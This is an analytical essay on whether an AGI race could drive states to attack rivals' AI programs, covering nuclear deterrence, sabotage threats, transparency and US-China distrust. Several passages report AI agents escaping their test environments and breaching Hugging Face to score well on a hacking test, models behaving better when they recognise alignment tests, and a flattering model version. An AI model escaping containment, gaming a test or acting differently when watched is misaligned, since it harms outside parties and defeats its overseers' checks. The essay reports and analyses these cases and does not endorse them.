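Missile defense is also difficult because the defender has less than 30 minutes to track perhaps hundreds of warheads, tell them apart from decoys and hit them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. An attacker can add missiles that maneuver unpredictably, and decoys usually cost less than the interceptors they use up.

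A perfect missile shield wouldn't solve the problem either, because nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it fears American missile defenses. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

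Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among that country's five biggest problems by then. He complains that some discussions assume AGI could do anything physics permits. If so, he says, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it, and the rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere. This is a good reason to distrust arguments that rely on unlimited powers, but it doesn't establish what the real limits are.

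### What this does to the case for attack

If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons both increase the harm a state would suffer by attacking and reduce the harm an attack could prevent. In the earlier example, attacking would do the state 40 units of harm and the rival's success would do it 100, so a state that was sure its attack would work needed to put the chance of the rival's success above 40 percent. Suppose the risk of nuclear war raises the harm from attacking to 90, while the state's own arsenal limits its loss from the rival's success to 60. The threshold is then 150 percent, so even certainty that the rival would succeed could not justify an attack.

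A LawAI commentary argues that the winner of the race to AGI won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact. If AGI undermines deterrence, it argues, the result is dangerous whoever wins, because threatened states will take large risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

Fearon expects AGI to matter in war. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he worries more about terrorists with biological weapons and about propaganda that destroys public trust. He thinks the United States and China might share an interest in keeping the most dangerous biological and chemical capabilities from spreading.

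### Could a large lead make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) offers the most detailed case against this view. Pimpale agrees that no state can carry out a disarming strike today, but attributes this to cost rather than physics. In his example, the defense loses because an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. If AI cut the leading state's cost per interceptor to $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defense would win.

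The leading state could also afford enough radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes and follow mobile launchers. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider a strike. Pimpale thinks all this could be feasible by the mid-2030s.

Pimpale's figures support such large savings less than he suggests. At the two rocket companies he examines, the direct cost of products and launches makes up 31 to 51 percent of spending, and research and overhead make up the rest. If AI made all the research and overhead free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, but the interceptor example requires a factor of 100. Pimpale also expects savings on components, and military equipment involves more paperwork that AI could automate, so a tenfold reduction may be possible, though it looks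 optimistic.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build a usable first-strike force. The most favorable case for the attacker is a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. The plan also requires about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and a rival that saw them go up would have good reason to disperse its launchers and send its submarines to sea. Pimpale replies that the attacker could disguise some orbital weapons as harmless objects, such as space data centers, and that its stronger AI would let it adapt faster than the defender.

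The dispute also depends on how much retaliation a leader would accept. Winter-Levy describes two views. Most academics think a strike that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be nearly as pointless as one that destroyed half, because the remainder could still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The second view makes an imperfect strike more tempting, particularly to a leader who already expects a nuclear war.

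### Cheaper ways to keep up

A state that is behind may have better options than attacking. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, judge that China could very likely steal a leading American model. Theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A commenter on the article argues that theft is a form of sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage. That is reasonable as a point about power, but theft leaves the original data center running and is much less likely than an attack to start a war.

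Theft has limits, however. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model, and if the leader's AI were improving every few weeks, the copy would soon be out of date. Theft also doesn't help a government that mainly fears loss of control, because it would create a second dangerous project.

If China prefers to be a "fast follower," as Mueller suggests it might, it would also have less reason to attack, because an attack would damage the American research it hoped to copy and apply better. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private American laboratory.

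A state with a lead in AI may also need years to turn it into power. As Fearon notes, a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained operators and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. A rival that expects similar delays also expects to have time to respond, so it has less reason to attack as soon as a new model appears.

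An attack might also achieve little. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim can rebuild its data centers or move training elsewhere or underground. They list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear redline and a visible attack, and find that the sabotage standoff proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) lacks four of them and may lack the other three. This is a strong objection to relying on threats of sabotage, but weaker evidence that nobody will attack, because vague redlines and poor visibility also make it easier to attack by mistake.

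### Six routes to war

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a July 2025 paper by RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, considers a wider range of dangers. According to RAND's summary, it finds all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit mistakes.

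| Route to war | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- |
| **Balance-of-power shifts:** AI makes a state stronger, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression. | Nuclear retaliation remains possible however strong the state becomes. |
| **Preventive wars:** leaders attack to stop a rival from gaining a large advantage. | The attack risks the same retaliation, and leaders usually look for ways to avoid escalation. |
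| **Lower costs of aggression:** AI reduces the lives and money that a war would cost. | Cheaper conventional fighting does not make a nuclear war less destructive. |
| **Societal destabilization:** leaders respond to upheaval at home by starting trouble abroad. | A war with a nuclear power is a very dangerous distraction. |
| **Accidental actions:** a military AI does something its operators did not intend. | People can recognize the error and use crisis channels to contain it. |
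| **Decision-making distortions:** AI tools give leaders false or overly aggressive advice. | Human advisers and institutions can challenge the advice. |

These reasons for thinking an attack unlikely are most convincing for deliberate wars. Mueller cites historical research finding that wars rarely, if ever, begin by accident. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

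But a human with final authority can still decide badly. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI systems could flood leaders with information during a crisis, speed up escalation and worsen ordinary errors of judgment. This seriously challenges the reassurance that human oversight will catch bad advice, because the people responsible for it would be under the same pressure. The warning is less relevant to whether a government would choose to attack an AI project in calmer times.

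### What leaders believe

Mueller, who helped write *Six Ways*, also identifies a weakness in Fearon's argument. Leaders act on what they believe about AI, so fear of a disarming strike could lead one to attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. In the example above, a leader who thinks a rival's AGI will make his arsenal useless might put the loss from its success at 300 instead of 60. Even with no change to the submarines, the threshold for attack would then fall from 150 percent to 30 percent.

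Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported a similar warning from RAND that better AI analysis of sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and lead them to take more drastic steps.

Such beliefs don't have to lead to an attack on AI. Russia responded to its fears about missile defense by developing new ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Building decoys or putting more submarines to sea is usually safer than bombing a nuclear power, and Fearon thinks states would do this if AI threatened their forces. Winter-Levy warns that such responses have their own dangers, since letting junior officers launch weapons in case headquarters is destroyed also makes an unauthorized launch more likely.

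An attack becomes more likely if leaders think no countermeasure would work. More decoys won't reassure leaders who expect a superintelligence to see through all of them. AI companies may unintentionally encourage this belief, because impressive predictions help them attract investment.

### Sabotage below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear deterrence provides much less protection against covert sabotage. No American president could credibly threaten nuclear war over one corrupted training run, especially if nobody could prove who was responsible. Mueller thinks some level of attack certainly carries little or no risk of a nuclear response, though neither side may know in advance where that level ends. Wildeford and Delaney find that the American nuclear policy of 2018 leaves open a nuclear response to a very destructive cyberattack. That possibility should discourage attacks on a whole power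 grid more than quiet interference with one laboratory.

Retaliating in kind may not help either. A state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI program in exchange for damaging the leader's, since the leader's is stronger. Mueller also observes that a low chance of success doesn't deter an attack that has almost no downside. Doubts about whether AGI will bring dominance should therefore reduce the appeal of missile strikes much more than the appeal of sabotage.

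Since covert attacks tend to do less damage, though, this gap in deterrence may not allow anyone to stop a large program.

### How the argument looks in late 2026

Some analysts who considered attack unlikely also expected AGI to be years away. Writing in 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that governments and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. Vaynman and Volpe expected AGI in the early to mid-2030s and thought no major power would gain a large lead.

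Progress in software has been faster than those dates might suggest. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Pimpale had expected AI to handle multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s. He used a stricter standard of reliability, but his forecast for software now looks slow.

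The expectation of a small lead has held up better, at least for public models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap could be larger if unreleased models are included, and faster AI research could widen it.

None of this makes the ocean easier to search, removes Fearon's physical obstacles, or makes a disarming strike easier to test. The bigger change is in how long defenders may have to respond. Winter-Levy argues that dangerous "windows of vulnerability" open when one state's AI improves faster than another can protect its nuclear forces. During parts of the Cold War, the United States became surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines before the Soviets adapted, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

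A state could see its rival building a new network of satellites or underwater sensors, but it might not see a sudden improvement in how the rival analyzed existing data. It could therefore be in danger without knowing it, or fear a breakthrough that had never happened.

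## The case that uncertainty is the danger and reassurance the remedy

In the first paper of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger in an AGI race is misjudgment, such as a government attacking over a breakthrough its rival never made. She expects rivals to misread each other most in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", the long period when everyone knows that very powerful AI is coming but nobody can tell who is close. She concludes that a faster race could be safer, as long as the competitors can follow each other's progress.

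### Kreps's case for getting there sooner

Kreps attributes Jervis's security dilemma mostly to ambiguity, which leads states to assume the worst about each other. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AI is harder to judge than nuclear weapons because there are no missiles to count and much of the progress is in private code and data. That progress belongs to companies, whose work may alarm a foreign government even when their own government intends no threat.

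The early Cold War supports her point about ambiguity better than her point about speed. American fears of a "missile gap" faded in 1961 largely because new satellite photographs let analysts count how few long-range missiles the Soviets had, which did not require anyone to build missiles faster.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. She imagines it mainly as a tool governments could use to forecast the economic damage from sanctions or the chance that a proxy conflict would spread. If Washington and Beijing ran similar simulations and got similar answers, each would have a better idea of how the other would interpret a move. She wants governments and companies to build their own systems and agree on common ways of testing them, because she considers it unrealistic to put one under the United Nations.

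This part of the argument is weaker. Kreps concedes that shared systems could rest on the same mistaken assumption, and that one error could grow as it passed through a chain of decisions. A tool that predicts a rival's reactions could also help a planner find when the rival is least able to respond. Such a tool would also come too late for a government deciding whether to attack before AGI exists.

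### Brundage's case against speed

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the pace of AI development is itself the problem. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Brundage's evidence that speed leads to carelessness is how AI companies have behaved. They once held some new models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would have been catching more problems before release, and they weren't. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors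 did so.

Brundage describes two ways AI could lead to war. The first is a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated military systems would react to each other and do serious damage before any official understood what was happening. The second is a preventive attack, which he calls preemptive. Like Mueller, he thinks that fear for its nuclear forces could drive a state to strike first, even on incomplete information. Cold War leaders had years to work out ideas like mutual assured destruction and get used to talking to each other, but Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months.

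### Where the two disagree

Kreps and Brundage both think a badly informed government could start a war by mistake. Kreps worries about how long governments will have to guess, because each year gives them another chance to be wrong. Brundage worries that speed makes each year more dangerous by leaving officials less time to check an alarming report and engineers less time to test what they build.

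These claims are compatible, so what matters is which effect is larger. Suppose a slow race leaves states uncertain for ten years, with a 1 percent chance of a mistaken attack each year. The total risk is a little under 10 percent. A fast race that lasted three years would reduce it to about 3 percent if the yearly risk stayed the same. But if haste raised the yearly risk to 5 percent, the total would be about 14 percent, and the slow race would be safer. In this invented example, Kreps is right as long as racing multiplies the yearly risk by less than about 3.3. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers.

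Kreps and Brundage also make different assumptions about transparency. Kreps assumes a "moderate" level, enough for governments and rival companies to see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress, but not the code. She doesn't require inspections. This is a lot to assume, given her argument that outsiders have trouble judging AI progress. Brundage expects competition to reduce transparency, so he wants governments to create it through common safety standards, audits and rewards for taking part. He admits that this work is moving more slowly than AI is.

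Transparency probably matters more than the speed of the race. Without it, a faster race would leave governments still guessing, with less time to think, which is close to what Brundage fears. Kreps warns that a slow, fragmented race could produce a patchwork of secret "almost-AGIs", but a fast race without disclosure could produce them too.

Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so she thought there was a long period of uncertainty to shorten. The progress that METR measured in late 2026 fits Brundage's forecast better. If AGI is close anyway, going faster would gain little, and the useful part of Kreps's advice is to make progress easier to see. AGI also might not end the uncertainty, since rivals would immediately want to know how good its successor was.

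### RAND's objections to threats of sabotage

If misjudgment is the main danger, threatening to attack on uncertain evidence looks like a bad idea. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made this case against MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the same month that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it. Mazarr restates their objections in his later essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

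They doubted that the threat was credible, because without nuclear weapons neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. And they thought the threat might encourage a state to sprint toward superintelligence, since a state that reached it before the attack could use it to block the attack.

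Their most serious objection was about stability. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with "an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the nuclear comparison backwards, because it relies on striking first to enforce the rules.

The credibility and stability objections can both be right, because a threat can be too weak to stop a project and still frighten the people running it. The credibility objection applies much more to missiles than to cyberattacks, since a hacker might delay a project without reaching hundreds of buildings. MAIM's proponents expect states to try cyberattacks first. The stability objection applies to both kinds of attack, because a government that found intruders in its laboratories would have to guess whether they had come to steal or to destroy.

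### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr thinks MAIM is designed for the wrong danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, much sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one country take permanent control. Like Fearon, he thinks a lead in AI would probably take years to turn into power. He is more worried about a growing series of separate threats, such as a terrorist with a new pathogen or an AI system that does damage nobody ordered. Destroying another country's data centers would do little about most of these.

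Mazarr's alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", begins with the United States and China formally committing not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also collect as much intelligence as it could, avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt. Mazarr considers resilience the most important part, as do Frelinger and Mueller in their "Rideout" strategy.

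Each measure is meant to calm fears, but Jervis's security dilemma applies to all of them. A suspicious analyst in Beijing could find a hostile explanation for every one.

| American measure | How it should reduce the pressure to attack | How a suspicious rival could read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise not to attack | China has less reason to expect a strike. | Washington can withdraw the promise in a crisis. |
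| Collect more intelligence | American officials make fewer mistakes about Chinese progress. | The intruders are preparing sabotage. |
| Keep up in AI | American leaders don't fear sudden defeat. | The United States is trying to win outright. |
| Hide, disperse and harden AI sites | An attack would achieve little. | The United States is hiding a sprint to superintelligence. |

Hiding AI sites is the hardest of these to reconcile with reassurance. Kreps wants rivals to see where computing power is and how much there is, while Mazarr would conceal part of the system to protect it. As a compromise, a government could disclose its total computing power and test results but keep the location of its backup sites secret. Cold War superpowers had similar knowledge of each other's missile submarines, knowing roughly how many there were but not where. The rival would still have to guess about better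 algorithms, which can improve an AI without new chips.

Mazarr's argument depends heavily on AI progress being gradual, and he concedes that crossing a single profound threshold could change everything. The obvious candidate is AI research done entirely by AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratory leaders now discuss this openly, and that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

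Events in 2026 also give Mazarr some support. He expected alarming incidents well short of a decisive shift in power, and in September OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped their testing environment. A Chinese internet regulator responded by warning about "extreme loss of control". This is only one case, but the public reaction was closer to what Mazarr expected than to a rush to attack.

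### Could a rival exploit restraint?

The strongest objection to this case is that a rival may only pretend to hold back. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, compares Chinese behavior on AI to Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. The institute argues that because China is behind in the best models and the chips that run them, it gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. Brundage gives an even better example for this objection, the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then blatantly violated it.

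Kreps accepts that transparency is dangerous. She calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up can lose to one that stays closed, and says China might see an advantage in secrecy. She proposes proceeding in small steps that each side can check. To see why this helps, suppose a state would gain 5 from full openness if its rival were equally open and lose 20 if the rival were cheating. Opening up all at once makes sense only if the state is more than 80 percent sure that the rival is honest. If it opens up in ten equal steps and stops when it catches the rival cheating, it loses only 2 to a rival that cheats from the start, so it needs to be only about 29 percent sure.

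But this works only if the state catches the cheating at the first step. If it notices nothing until the tenth, it still loses 20. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident that the other is constrained too. She therefore proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in place of trust.

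Mazarr's proposal depends less on detecting cheating. He says there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem, and he treats intelligence, continued AI investment and resilience as insurance in case promises fail. He also doesn't ask the United States to slow down, so if Washington promised not to attack Chinese laboratories and China then raced ahead in secret, the United States would still have its own AI program. It would have given up an option that RAND's researchers consider impractical, and it could take that option back. The objection therefore applies more strongly to proposals for a joint slowdown than to Mazarr's pledge.

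A promise that requires so little sacrifice won't reassure a suspicious rival much. It also does little for a government that mainly fears loss of control, because China could keep the promise and still build an AI that nobody could control.

### Distrust in Beijing

Chinese officials suspect the opposite, that Americans use safety to preserve their lead. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. She suggests a modest aim for the talks, that each side learn enough about the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

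An American appeal for restraint in September 2026 shows how hard that is. In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development and said it would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. As ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported, China's foreign ministry responded by criticizing "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". By one estimate, China already had only a seventh of America's computing power, so a slowdown combined with chip controls understandably looked like a trap. Donald Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

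The distrust extends to the people and channels that might reduce it. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), Chinese officials see the United States as the main source of threats to AI safety. Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, wrote that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyberweapons. American officials allege that China sends spies to the unofficial dialogues between academics and retired officials. Such dialogues are among the easiest forms of reassurance, and RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* recommends similar meetings.

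Most of these Chinese complaints are about chips and containment, and few are about an attack on Chinese laboratories. Mazarr's pledge would address the fears that Hu Xijin expressed after the Stokes report, but not the larger grievance about chips and containment. China has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government says this may be changing, because Chinese laboratories have released a series of impressive models since April. If he is right, that supports Mazarr's view that a country that is keeping up has less to fear.

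Some signs also suggest that Chinese concern about AI is more than a bargaining position. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for a slowdown. A few days later Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but the short Chinese record of their meeting added little detail.

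Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, had expected the two governments to agree only on a statement of principles. He said concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis". Brundage notes that it took the Cuban missile crisis to produce a nuclear hotline, and he wants governments to find common ground on AI before an AI crisis occurs.

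## What a state can learn about a rival's AI, and how far to trust it

A government can learn something about a rival's AI program from photographs of data centers, chip counts, company publications and any secrets it manages to steal. But ordinary business produces most of the same signs as a rush to build superintelligence, and by late 2026 the signs easiest to see from outside had become a poor guide to what a model can do.

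### The warning signs

| Warning sign | What it can reveal | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Data center construction and power use** | How much computing a rival will be able to do, and roughly when | Most of the machines will serve ordinary customers. |
| **Chip purchases** | Plans for growth, often before any building opens | The buyer is planning a cloud service or fears export controls. |
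| **Published test results** | What released models could do when their developers tested them | The developer trained for the test or wants to impress investors. |
| **Safety reports** | Dangerous abilities and control problems that the developer found | A careful developer finds and admits more problems than a careless one. |
| **Incidents** | What a model does when nobody has planned for it | Security was poor, and the model was nothing special. |
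| **Sudden secrecy** | The developer may have something worth hiding. | It is hiding it from commercial competitors. |
| **Stolen or leaked information** | Plans and results that the public never sees | The document is old, false or one team's speculation. |

Data centers and chips are the easiest parts of a rival's AI program to watch, because satellites can photograph large buildings and big purchases leave commercial records. A state can use this evidence to estimate how much a rival could attempt. It is harder to establish what the rival is actually doing, since the same machines can answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next.

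Test results are more direct evidence, but companies mostly publish them for models they are ready to sell. The tests are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who measured the 27-hour tasks for METR, warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

A foreign government can't take a reassuring safety report at face value, even if the developer wrote it honestly, because a model that recognizes a test of its behavior may behave better in it than in real use. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake.

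Secrecy about AI reveals less to a rival than secrecy about nuclear physics once did. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists, who normally published their work, had stopped publishing on fission. AI companies now routinely keep most of their best methods secret, so a rival would have to distinguish unusual secrecy from the routine kind.

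### The observability critique

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks these difficulties could make MAIM fail, because it depends on each country noticing when the other's AI project has become dangerous enough to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025), he argues that governments will make mistakes in both directions. They may attack a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one until it has succeeded. For example, he imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, mistake this for a surge toward superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage it, when China is only getting ready to launch a nationwide cloud service.

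Arnold's main criticism of MAIM is that it relies too much on computing power, chips and data centers. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than comparable American ones, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

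He also doubts that spies could keep up. A breakthrough might come and go before an agency could confirm it, and the work is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. In 2025 he thought China probably had the easier job, because security at American laboratories was lax while Chinese companies worked closely with a government that watches its own population. American analysts had one advantage, because leading Chinese companies often let anyone download and test their models.

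Spying can itself cause trouble, because a state could use the same stolen files to judge a rival's progress or to overtake it, and the rival has no way to know which the spying state intends. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its program look weaker than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame poor visibility on the race itself. They say MAIM could improve visibility, because states are unlikely to let inspectors in quickly without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage would give them one. Without that threat, Hendrycks and Khoja expect laboratories to become heavily protected and rivals to panic about what is inside.

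Even if the race creates the problem, MAIM can make a mistake more dangerous. An agency that misreads a chip purchase normally writes a bad report, but if its government has promised to sabotage dangerous projects, the error may lead to an attack. It is also doubtful that MAIM encourages developers to open up. A developer that expects others to disable any dangerous project they can see might welcome inspectors, or it might hide the dangerous part. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on developers more often welcoming inspectors, and I can find no strong reason in it to expect that.

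However, Arnold's own evidence doesn't show that surprise leads to attack. DeepSeek's release of R1 shocked the markets and embarrassed some analysts, but no state responded with an attack. Officials could take their time studying R1 because DeepSeek had published it, and a model that a rival had kept private would be a more dangerous surprise.

### Computing power and capability

Newer evidence mostly supports Arnold on computing power. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies use loss to agree on limits.

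He also disclosed how little computing the company's models had needed. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Many used far fewer, and outsiders had often guessed too high, according to the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin in *Anthropic Publishes Its Loss Curves, Revealing Three Powerful Internal Models* (2026). California and New York impose extra safety duties on a model's developer at the 10²⁶ level.

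One of those outsiders, Vladimir Nesov, explained his error in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He said he had estimated one family of Claude models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which implied hardware equal to some 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He now thinks about 25,000 would have been enough. That many chips would fit in a single data center of ordinary size. Another commenter concluded that covert projects must be easier than people had assumed.

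This is probably right, but it can be overstated. Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov estimates that even with the better methods of 2026, matching Claude Fable 5.0, a leading model from June, would still take about 10²⁶ operations, far more than a basement laboratory could perform. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, the main training run and the later stages of training. A count of all the chips in a country is therefore still a useful guide to how much research it can do, but a much worse guide to what any one model can do, which a government deciding whether to attack would want to know.

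A state that stole a rival's loss figures still couldn't reliably tell how capable the rival's models were. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well, and loss doesn't capture what it gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. A third model, GPT-4.5, had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored only 137, so an agency with only the loss figures would have wrongly judged GPT-4.5 to be more capable than o3.

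Kaplan also warns that a company trying to stay under an agreed limit could make its model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. A government could do the same to make its AI program look less advanced.

His charts included three models that Anthropic had not released, from August, September and November. The November model scored 186.3 on the index, against 179.4 for the company's best public model, a larger gap than between some of its earlier releases. Jiqizhixin published a detailed account for Chinese readers within hours. Beijing could therefore learn from a blog post that the strongest American models had not been released, though it had to take Anthropic's word for the scores. It only learned about the August model in December, unless its intelligence services had found out earlier.

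### When the experts disagree about an acceleration

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss on November 22. Two days later, METR published an analysis of 13 OpenAI models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), based on the company's measurements of loss on samples of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

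A foreign analyst could easily read that chart as the start of an intelligence explosion, with AI speeding up its own development, but there is a more mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the computing power that had accumulated. The user doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks any more exciting theory should have to explain the evidence better. Improvement in the models' measured capabilities had also sped up by far less than a factor of seven.

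People disagreed in the same way about Anthropic. METR had spent part of the autumn inside the company, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how much AI was speeding up research there. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought took the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). A pseudonymous writer on LessWrong was less impressed, noting in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. On this view, Anthropic was only catching up with a method OpenAI already had.

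Even the 2024 acceleration depends on the choice of measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the acceleration in three of four measures. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed steady progress.

These people were arguing in good faith about companies that had volunteered their data. METR's assessors had far better access than any spy is likely to get, and they still found that much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Anthropic's researchers were unsure too. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. As a result, foreign governments could read METR's broad conclusions but couldn't check them.

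This is a problem for the redline that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer, a large fleet of AI systems doing research without people. In the autumn of 2026, even independent experts inside a laboratory found it hard to say how far along the laboratory was. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee it and where the computing power goes. A worried government would want these figures about its rival, but would have little reason to believe them without a way to check.

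### Two events as a rival would have seen them

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During a routine test of their hacking ability, the agents got out of the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face to try to do well on the test. OpenAI says in its technical report that nobody intended this, and that a powerful unreleased research model was responsible for much of it.

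The facts came out slowly. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that its agents were behind the attack only when it contacted Hugging Face about something its own investigation had found. At the end of July, the company said that its agents had also breached other services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*). In late August, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed warning signs for weeks. In mid-September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the probing had begun in May.

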